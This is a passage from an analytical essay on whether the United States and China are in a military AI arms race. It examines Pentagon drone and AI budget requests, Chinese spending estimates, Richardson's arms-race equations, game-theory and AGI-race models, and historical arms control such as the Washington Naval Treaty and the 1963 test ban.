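Within the drone programme, only the $4.5 billion for software and controls is clearly for autonomy. The logistics money would pay for items like leased sites and thousands of container platforms. The aircraft and boats may carry a lot of AI or almost none, since people can operate drones by remote control. On the narrowest count, which includes only the $4.5 billion, AI accounts for 0.3 percent of the request, less than half of Scharre's share.

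Adding the three AI items outside the drone programme brings the total to $53.4 billion, or 3.7 percent. That happens to be very close to the headline figure for DAWG, but most of the $53.4 billion is for computing centres. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) give another total, $58.5 billion, which combines AI with a project to link command systems across the armed forces. These larger totals are not strictly comparable with Scharre's figure, which covered only research and development.

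The 24,070 percent increase is also misleading, because DAWG was a small new office and the Pentagon was already spending on drones elsewhere. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. The Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defence against drones for fiscal 2026. For 2027 it sought more than $70 billion for the two together, roughly four times as much. If spending rose that much in a year, the growth would be abnormal by anyone's threshold.

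### What Congress has approved

Congress has approved almost none of this. The Pentagon asked for only $1 billion of DAWG's money through the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion was part of a $350 billion request for a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. All the AI items in the table were in that $350 billion request.

CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reports that that bill had made little progress by late August. The House had passed a budget resolution, the necessary first step, which allowed $60 billion for defence. The Senate had put off voting on its version, which had the same figure. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that in November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services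 Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

Congress had not passed a full-year ordinary budget either. On 3 December the government was still running on a stopgap law due to expire on the 11th (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Such laws continue the previous year's funding and, unless Congress writes in an exception, prevent the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates, limits that would be unusual in an arms race.

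The bills under discussion better indicate what DAWG might receive. In June, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a bill that provides the $1 billion in the ordinary request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft that Republican appropriators released in November, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. That includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, for a total of about $4 billion if this is added to the original $1 billion.

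Even $1 billion would be more than four times what DAWG received in 2026, but less than 2 percent of the plan, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). An increase to $4 billion would add less than half a percent to total defence spending, and at that size Scharre's argument holds again. Other parts of the plan are in a similar position. Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) reports that the start-up money for the autonomous warfare command Hegseth has announced was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill.

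### Total military spending in the United States

Wallace's criteria apply to a state's total military spending, and by that measure the American figures look more like an arms race. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,073 billion, 28 percent more than the base budget in the 2026 act, before adjusting for inflation. The committee calls it the largest annual investment of its kind in American history in real terms.

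The true growth rate is probably much lower, because the 2026 base leaves out a large sum. A reconciliation law of July 2025 gave the military about $157 billion more, which it can commit at any time until fiscal 2029. Cushman, in *Pentagon Budget 2026*, reports that $15 billion of this was for bringing low-cost weapons into production, with some funding for AI. Counting all $157 billion as 2026 spending makes the Senate's figure for 2027 about 8 percent higher than the 2026 total, while counting half makes it about 17 percent higher.

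Wallace measures outlays, the money a government has actually paid out. Congress's figures are permissions to spend, and the payments can come years later. The Senate committee complains that almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. So American spending may pass Wallace's threshold in 2027, but nobody will know until Congress has passed a budget and the Pentagon has spent it. Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, said there was "zero" chance of Congress approving the full $1.15 trillion requested through the ordinary budget.

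If spending passes the threshold, AI will not be the main reason. The Senate draft has $47.2 billion to buy more munitions and speed up their production, nearly eight times what it has for drones and counter-drone systems. Arms races are also supposed to consume a growing share of a nation's wealth, but the committee puts its record budget at 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

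### What is known about Chinese spending

Wallace's criteria require at least two states to be building up abnormally fast, and the data on China are much poorer. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it leaves out some military spending, so outside estimates are higher. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the total for 2024 at about $314 billion, up 7 percent after inflation.

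Growth of 7 percent a year is above Wallace's norm of 4 to 5 percent but below his threshold for an arms race, and just below Diehl's. A budget growing at that rate still doubles in about ten years, so one could fairly call the cut-off arbitrary. But an arms-race label based on that doubling would depend on the long-term growth of China's whole military, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

China publishes no total for military AI spending, and the most careful outside estimate is already old. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related contracts from more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records published in 2020. It estimated that the People's Liberation Army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. Bloomberg Government found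 $5 billion in the American budget for the same year, but the Chinese figure covers purchases and the American one covers research, so comparing them can't establish which country was spending more.

Published contracts omit secret purchases, which could be the most important ones. They also omit work that civilian ministries, universities or state-owned companies pay for. This is a particular problem in China because of military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. A laboratory with a civilian budget may be doing military work, or may only be calling its work strategic to get a grant. A dollar also buys more engineering time in Chengdu than in California. An estimate for 2020 is a poor guide to 2026, because both countries' AI industries grew enormously in between.

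The test therefore gives no result for China. The United States has requested a fourfold increase in spending on drones and defences against them, but has not yet funded it. It is not publicly known whether China has matched even the part that Congress may approve.

### Reasons for the American increase

Wallace counts abnormal growth as an arms race only if rivalry causes it. The officials who defend the drone request mostly cite wars already under way. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who leads DAWG, told a conference in September that he worried about losing the money because of what he had seen in Ukraine and in Operation Epic Fury, the American war with Iran. He gave the example of an enemy attacking a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. Space Force Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget in April, also cited Ukraine, where drones now fight other drones. He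 said that drones and the defences against them now evolve within weeks, rather than the years that defence production usually takes.

These reasons to buy drones would apply even if China had none. But Replicator was meant particularly for the Pacific, where China is the most likely opponent, and the Senate committee lists China first among four threatening adversaries. The Pentagon may well be learning from Ukraine to prepare for a war with China. Marks said all of DAWG's systems are classified, so outsiders can't check which enemy they are designed for.

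Domestic politics also influenced the request, most obviously in the use of reconciliation. The White House's budget office said that reconciliation would separate "Republican priorities from Democrat waste" and avoid giving Democrats matching increases for civilian programmes. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave more practical reasons. The procedure allows more time to commit the money, which suits fast-changing technology, and the Pentagon also used it for one-off increases. Breaking Defense noted that the 2027 surge could therefore last only a year. If so, it would look very little like the spirals of spending that Wallace had in mind.

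By September Hurst was preparing for the money not to arrive. In Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026), he said some technologies needed funding immediately, others needed more research, and the department would have to ask what could wait until 2028. Setting priorities this way is ordinary budgeting, which doesn't rule out a race but fits poorly with Hegseth's orders to act "as if we were at war". Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, said the $1.5 trillion total had no "grounding in actual military need".

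The evidence on causes is therefore mixed, and most of it comes from officials who were asking for money. They had a strong incentive to cite whichever threat Congress would find most persuasive, and in 2026 that was Iran as much as China.

### Whether AI can be the object of an arms race

Some critics think it is a mistake to apply these measures to AI at all. Heather Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre, who quotes Roff, begins his own case with the point that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies and civilians both use. Counting a country's power stations would not show whether it was in an arms race. Private companies do most of the spending on AI, and Scharre observes that including their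 money would make the totals much larger but weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race.

*Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, by Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter, proposes the term "geopolitical innovation race" as an alternative to "arms race". States in an innovation race compete to be first with new technology and to gain its economic and political benefits, including military ones. The relevant measures would be patents, research, skilled workers and private investment. A country could be competing intensely by all of these measures while its army bought very little AI.

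The objection works better against the view that every new chatbot matters militarily than against the narrower claim that states are racing to put AI into weapons. Engines aren't weapons either, but countries have raced to build the tanks and bombers that need them. A drone that finds and attacks a target by itself is clearly a weapon. The sensible way to test the narrower claim is to count AI-enabled weapons, but this is very hard to do from either country's public budgets.

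A different reply is that races can be about quality. Under Gray's definition, adversaries who are rapidly "improving" their weapons can be racing even if they aren't buying more of them. The naval race between Britain and Germany was partly about quality. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own.

Spending is a poor guide to an arms race when the improvement is in software. Once a company has written a better targeting program, installing it on another thousand drones costs very little. Two armies could copy and counter each other's software every few weeks without either budget growing by 10 percent. A small AI budget is therefore weaker evidence against a race than a small shipbuilding budget would have been in 1906.

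Scharre himself accepts a version of this argument. Biologists speak of an arms race when predators and prey evolve in response to each other, for instance when both become faster and neither ends up better off. Scharre thinks military decisions could speed up in a similar way. If one state lets machines react to attacks without waiting for a person, its rival's human commanders become too slow, so the rival automates as well. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". If both sides automated, they would have less control over a war, and neither would have gained an advantage.

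In 2021 Scharre warned of a future "arms race in speed". He did not claim that it had begun, and he admits that it doesn't meet the traditional definition of an arms race. He compares it with financial markets, where automated trading at superhuman speed has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any equivalent themselves.

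The same reasoning can apply to how quickly each military adopts new AI, which is closest to what Hegseth's strategy describes. Adoption speed could be measured as the time between a model's release and its arrival in military units. There would be a race if that time kept shrinking in both countries because each was responding to the other. The strategy's 30-day target suggests what the United States intends, but not how fast units actually receive the models or whether its rival is responding.

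Under such definitions, calling a competition an arms race indicates much less about how dangerous it is, or whether it is any worse than usual. Wallace's thresholds are meant to separate arms races from states' ordinary efforts to improve their forces, which almost never stop. If any rapid improvement with a rival in mind counts as a race, then the United States and China are in an AI arms race, but they are probably also in races over satellites, submarines and radar.

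## Does rivalry between states make a race unavoidable?

The case for inevitability starts from the fact that nobody can make a great power keep a promise. If AI could decide a war, a government that held back would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and misplaced trust could mean defeat. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, adds that software and training data are easy to hide or falsify, so outsiders could never be sure that a country was keeping its word. Inspections would also create opportunities for spying. Ferguson, who discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, doubts that the United States or China would accept any limits in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expects them to cooperate only on narrower problems, such as preventing AI from starting a war by accident.

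*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a blunter version of the argument from the commentator Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

These arguments are plausible, but they depend on what the technology can do and what each state knows about the other. Simple mathematical models make it easier to see which conditions matter.

### How arming can feed on itself

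Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, devised the classic model of an arms race. Let x and y be the amounts of arms that two countries hold. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each amount changes:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The first country builds arms faster the more its rival has, and the coefficient a measures how strongly it reacts. It builds more slowly the more arms it already has to pay for, and m measures how much this cost slows it. The constant g represents grievances and ambitions that would lead it to arm even if its rival had no arms. In the second equation, b, n and h play the same roles for the other country.

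Arming settles down if mn is greater than ab, which means that the drag of cost outweighs the two countries' reactions to each other. If g and h are both 1, m and n are both 0.5, and a and b are both 0.3, then mn is 0.25 and ab is 0.09, so the build-up stops. Each country then holds 5 units, which is the solution to 0.3x − 0.5x + 1 = 0.

If a and b are 0.6 instead, ab is 0.36 and the build-up never stops. Each country's arms now grow at a rate of 0.1x + 1, which increases as x does. If time is measured in years and both countries start with no arms, each has about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty.

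Rivalry always adds arms in this model, but it doesn't always produce a runaway race. When arms levels settle at 5 units for each country, rivalry accounts for 3 of those units, because each country would stop at 2 if neither reacted to the other.

One country that reacts weakly can also be enough to prevent a runaway race. If a is 0.6 but b is only 0.3, their product, 0.18, is below 0.25, and the two countries settle at about 16 and 11 units. If goodwill replaces grievances, so that g and h are both −1, even the more reactive pair will disarm from any equal level below 10 units, but they will race from any equal level above it.

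Nobody can say which case describes military AI, because estimating a and b would take years of comparable figures from both countries, and China doesn't publish them. Commercial investment probably pushes AI towards the runaway case, because private companies pay for much of the research and cost therefore restrains governments less. But Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, models people who do think before they act.

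### Why a state might arm when it would rather that nobody did

Suppose two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to arm or hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for the state making the decision.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Arm | 4 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two rival states each choose whether to arm, and a higher score means a better outcome. If the rival holds back, a state scores 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If the rival arms, it scores 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Both states therefore arm and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. People who call an AI race inevitable usually have something like this in mind.

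Suppose the payoff from arming while the rival holds back is 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a lead would be brief or dangerous to pursue. The state should still arm if the rival arms, but it should now hold back if the rival holds back. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p + (1 − p) on average and arming is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

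Fear of losing doesn't in itself make restraint irrational, but restraint can then require more trust than rivals are likely to have. Suppose that being the only state to hold back is a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1. The second game is still a trust dilemma, since a state that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to arm. But it now has to be more than 93 percent sure before holding back makes sense.

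States in a prisoner's dilemma can still hold back from arming if they play it every year with no known end. Suppose both hold back until one catches the other arming, after which both arm for good. Restraint gives each state a payoff of 3 a year, while cheating gives 4 a year until the rival finds out and 2 a year from then on. If the rival finds out after a year, cheating brings no gain as long as a state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If detection takes five years, next year's payoff has to count for about 87 percent as much as this year's, so both states have to be more patient when cheating can be hidden for longer.

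### Advantage, defence and detection

Jervis used the same games in his 1978 article to explain when rivals cooperate. A state is more likely to cooperate when it would gain less by exploiting its rival's restraint, lose less if the rival exploited its restraint, or suffer more if both armed. Cooperation is also more likely when each side expects it from the other.

Whether rivalry makes a race unavoidable depends largely on how large an advantage the new weapon brings and how long it lasts. If a rival can copy the weapon within months, a state gains little by having it first and can survive being second. But if the weapon could win a war outright in those months, states have a stronger reason to race.

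Jervis focused mainly on defence. When defence is easier than attack, a state that misjudges its rival usually has time to recover. When defensive weapons also look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. The worst case is when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. Much the same vision software could guide a drone that intercepts attackers and a drone that attacks, and an army can change the software without changing anything a satellite could see. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control, partly because its civilian and military uses also look alike. This similarity also makes cheating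 harder to detect. It is less clear whether AI favours attack, since it could help attackers find targets but could also help defenders shoot down missiles and drones.

In Glaser's theory, whether arming is rational also depends on what states know about each other's motives. A state has good reason to arm if its rival is "greedy", which means it wants more territory or power even when it is secure. If the rival wants only security, the state may do better to hold back, because arming would make the rival more fearful, while restraint could show that neither side is greedy. Governments rarely know which kind of rival they face, so they must weigh the danger of being too weak against the danger of provoking a state that would have left them alone.

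In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Glaser separates arms races that are a state's best response to its circumstances from those it enters for worse reasons, such as pressure from its own armed forces. So two states that are racing did not necessarily have to.

### What models of an AI race assume

Most formal models of AI competition are about a race to AGI or superintelligence. One group assumes a race will happen and is used to study how dangerous it would be. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster for everyone.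 The model also includes "enmity", which at its maximum makes a rival's success as bad for a team as a disaster.

In the simplest version of the model, the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose dropping every precaution helps a team in the race as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. With two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is then 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams with half as much enmity, the risk falls to zero, because neither gains enough from winning to justify cutting any precautions.

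Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If capability matters twice as much as in that example, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about either team's capability take no risks. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, and if everyone's capability is public, it is about 42 percent. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

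In that model the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves out luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the state with the lower score win sometimes. In this version, a race is more "decisive" the more a small lead improves a state's chance of winning, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In other races it tends to reduce the danger, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard.

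Their best historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States built up quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have removed much of the reason for hurrying. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, gave Americans a reason to hurry by showing them that their rival was close, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed US satellite programme a higher priority.

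*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a state that is behind will often wait before using a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the weaker state isn't very capable, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

These models can help judge how to make a race safer, but they can't show that a race is unavoidable, because their players have no option to agree not to race. Other models include that option, and their results depend heavily on what the modellers assume states care about.

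*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, so pausing for safety can only make a state worse off, and racing is the best choice by assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a catastrophe, but assumes that the first state to reach AGI would in effect end the other's sovereignty. If states believe that coming second would be infinitely bad, no finite risk would give them a reason to slow down.

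Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave open whether rivalry makes a race unavoidable, but derive a condition under which it would. In their model, each of two countries develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a trust dilemma, where mutual restraint is stable, if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the left side is 1.2, so mutual restraint is stable if c is greater than 1.2.

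In this model, both countries may accelerate however terrible the catastrophe would be. The model assumes that once one country accelerates, both face the full harm c whatever the other does, so the other might as well accelerate too. That assumption is questionable, and Abraham and colleagues say the result could change if two reckless programmes were more dangerous than one. Their model also assumes that someone will certainly build AGI, so the countries choose only how fast to build it.

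They extend the model to a competition that lasts many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely in any given round and if developing at the normal pace brings better returns in the meantime. The threat of future punishment, which usually sustains cooperation in repeated games, is weaker here because the game ends when AGI arrives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

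### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In October 2025 thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute replied that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited plans by the head of Alibaba to spend more than $53 billion on a path to superintelligence. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it is weaker if China stops too.

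Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two self-interested states would stop racing. They assume that a state that races faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and that pausing removes this risk but slows the state down. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states.

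| Value of coming second | Uncertainty about who will win | Racing is always better if a catastrophe costs less than | Pausing is always better if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0 | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. In the first row, if a catastrophe were five times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause would be stable, but only if each state trusted the other to stick to it.

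When one state is clearly ahead, it can pause while the other races to catch up. This happens at costs from about 1.4 to 3.6 if the leader would win an equal contest 88 percent of the time and the other conditions are those of the first row. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". It is a problem for anyone who expects a comfortable American lead to bring mutual restraint.

The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers varied widely. A lower risk makes racing more attractive. At 5 percent, the 1.6 in the first row rises to about 2.9, so a joint pause could hold only if states thought a catastrophe was almost three times as bad as winning is good.

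*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses a simpler model, in which a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. A 10 percent chance of an uncontrolled AI is enough for a trust dilemma if that outcome would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent chance is enough if it would be 99 times as bad. At the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues use, it would have to be almost six times as bad. The threshold in their model is lower, mainly because states can still win safely after a pause, so they give up less by pausing.

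In practice, the outcome depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, and cite Biden's executive order on AI safety, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new national safety institutes. But Trump has revoked the order, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him proclaiming in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If American policy follows that slogan, the country's leaders may judge the harm from a catastrophe to be well below any of these thresholds, whatever researchers think.

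### Does decisive advantage justify racing?

The most ambitious argument for racing is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over nuclear powers. On this view, no country could safely let a rival build it first, so each has to try to win. The argument's best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the premises of this argument but try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what is at stake.

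If both are true, a rival that saw an American project nearing success would have good reason to attack its data centres before the project finished. Protecting the project from spies wouldn't solve this, because a rival that couldn't steal the model would have no other way left to avoid defeat. If spies could steal it, the rival would keep up and the United States would lose its lead. The United States could escape the danger if its rivals didn't understand superintelligence, but then it would have no need to race them. It could also escape if China thought China might win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

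The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, because other states could match slow progress. But sudden progress leaves little time to develop and test ways of controlling the system. If the system could defeat every army in the world, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which could make it much easier for them to stage a coup and end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

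Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those numbers, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. They argue that verification could therefore be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

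These payoffs are illustrations, though, and the conclusion depends on mutual restraint being better than racing alone. A government that trusted its engineers and didn't expect an attack could reasonably disagree. *The Manhattan Trap* itself gives an example in which a rational state races. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it races, and a 20 percent chance of China building superintelligence if it holds back. If a Chinese success would be as bad as losing control, racing is the smaller risk.

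### Replies from those who favour racing

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could be dangerous and argues that this is a reason to get ahead. A country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* responds that he assumes China would not attack first, that it would accept America's terms or could be defeated without unacceptable damage, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. The last assumption looks weakest given the Trump administration's recent record. But Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead allows more testing, provided that the state keeps the lead and chooses to use it that way.

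Others doubt that a race would lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* opposes racing but gives two good reasons for doubting this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence won't feel compelled to race for it either. The second reason is harder to answer, because fear of nuclear retaliation could deter an attack even if both sides understood what was at stake. It might not, perhaps, if one side saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

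Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, defends a faster and more open race. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which no state knows how close its rivals are, and that such a race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Rivals who feel they are racing also have strong reasons for secrecy, which makes the open race Kreps describes hard to imagine.

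The strongest objection to *The Manhattan Trap* is about trust. Ash thinks a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce, and Ferguson thinks it would be almost impossible to verify. Under the paper's payoffs this hardly matters, because a state needs only 11 percent confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back too. But Cold War hawks said "better dead than Red", and officials might feel the same way about losing an AI race. If they value holding back alone at −50 instead of 0, they need to be more than 86 percent sure that their rival will hold back. Anyone who fears Chinese domination that much can accept the rest of the paper's argument and still want to race.

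Critics of racing can also deny that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. James Fearon argues that even very capable AI could not reliably destroy a nuclear power's weapons in a first strike. The attacker could never test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that one country could get far enough ahead. An AI that could defeat today's armed forces might give no decisive advantage over a rival whose model is only slightly less advanced, and current security can't stop a capable state from stealing the best model.

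If they are right, coming second would be bad but survivable, and states have less reason to race or to attack. But Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has the same incentives as one that is right.

### Drones and targeting software

Most of the AI that armed forces are buying now is far from superintelligence. A drone that fails may kill the wrong people, but it won't threaten the survival of the country that built it. These systems therefore mostly lack the risk of shared catastrophe that makes restraint attractive in the AGI models. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues, c is small, so even a modest military advantage can produce a prisoner's dilemma. In this respect, the case for inevitability is stronger for drones and targeting software than for superintelligence.

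But a prisoner's dilemma only implies that both states will arm, not how much they will buy or how fast. Richardson's model shows that two countries can react to each other for years and still reach stable levels of arms. Competition over drones also has no final round, so a state that cheats on an agreement will face its rival's response. Whether that prospect deters cheating depends largely on how soon the rival would notice. It would probably notice a change in the number of drones sooner than a change in their software.

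Governments can also make it less dangerous to be wrong about a rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race to advanced AI rather than on winning or slowing it. It would do this partly by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Such measures could reduce the harm a state suffers if it holds back and its rival does not. In the trust dilemma described earlier, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint from two-thirds to a half.

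## Have states avoided or limited arms races, and could they limit this one?

In game theory, rivals can hold back from building a new weapon if it would bring only a small advantage, or if each would soon catch the other cheating. Governments have sometimes done so under such conditions. But they have also raced against opponents who weren't racing, and the Soviet Union secretly broke one of the most ambitious disarmament treaties. These cases give a rough guide to which kinds of military AI governments might be able to limit.

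### Racing against nobody

In a 2022 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl urged policymakers to be wary of claims about new arms races. They gave two examples of Americans hurrying to beat a rival that was far behind or had dropped out.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only eight months earlier. But in 1942, as the Manhattan Project was getting under way, the German authorities decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept only a modest research programme. The Americans learned this in November 1944, when an intelligence mission captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because there was no German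 bomb to beat, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

A real race followed when Stalin gave the small Soviet programme top priority after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. It would probably have built one eventually, but the American bomb programme, begun to counter Germany, made the matter urgent.

The other example was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs disproved it the next year, but the United States kept building missiles and by 1967 had 1,000 of the new Minuteman type alone. Khrushchev, who knew how far behind the Soviet Union was, tried to make up some of the difference in 1962 by secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba.

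The two false alarms show that sincere alarm among well-informed people is poor evidence of what a rival is doing, and that a programme can easily continue after the reason for starting it has gone. They don't show that American fears about Chinese AI are mistaken. A mistake about AI would be harder to correct than one about missiles. Satellites settled the argument about missiles because missiles and their launch sites are large, but they can't photograph targeting software.

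### Limits on battleships, nuclear tests and lasers

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their fleets of battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty set the total tonnage of these fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, in that order. The governments scrapped dozens of ships, some half built, and promised to start no new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions.

Battleships were the main measure of naval power at the time, so these states were giving up something they valued. Agreement was easier because only five states were involved and all were short of money after the First World War. Battleships also took years to build, in shipyards that foreign observers could watch. But the treaty did not cap the number of cruisers, which are smaller, and the navies competed in building those until the three largest agreed to limit them in 1930. Japan, which was expanding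 in China and resented its lower ratio, gave notice in 1934 and left the system at the end of 1936.

Enemies have agreed to limit nuclear testing. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect such tests from far away, and fallout had alarmed voters. The treaty left out underground tests because the countries couldn't agree on inspections. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept three at most.

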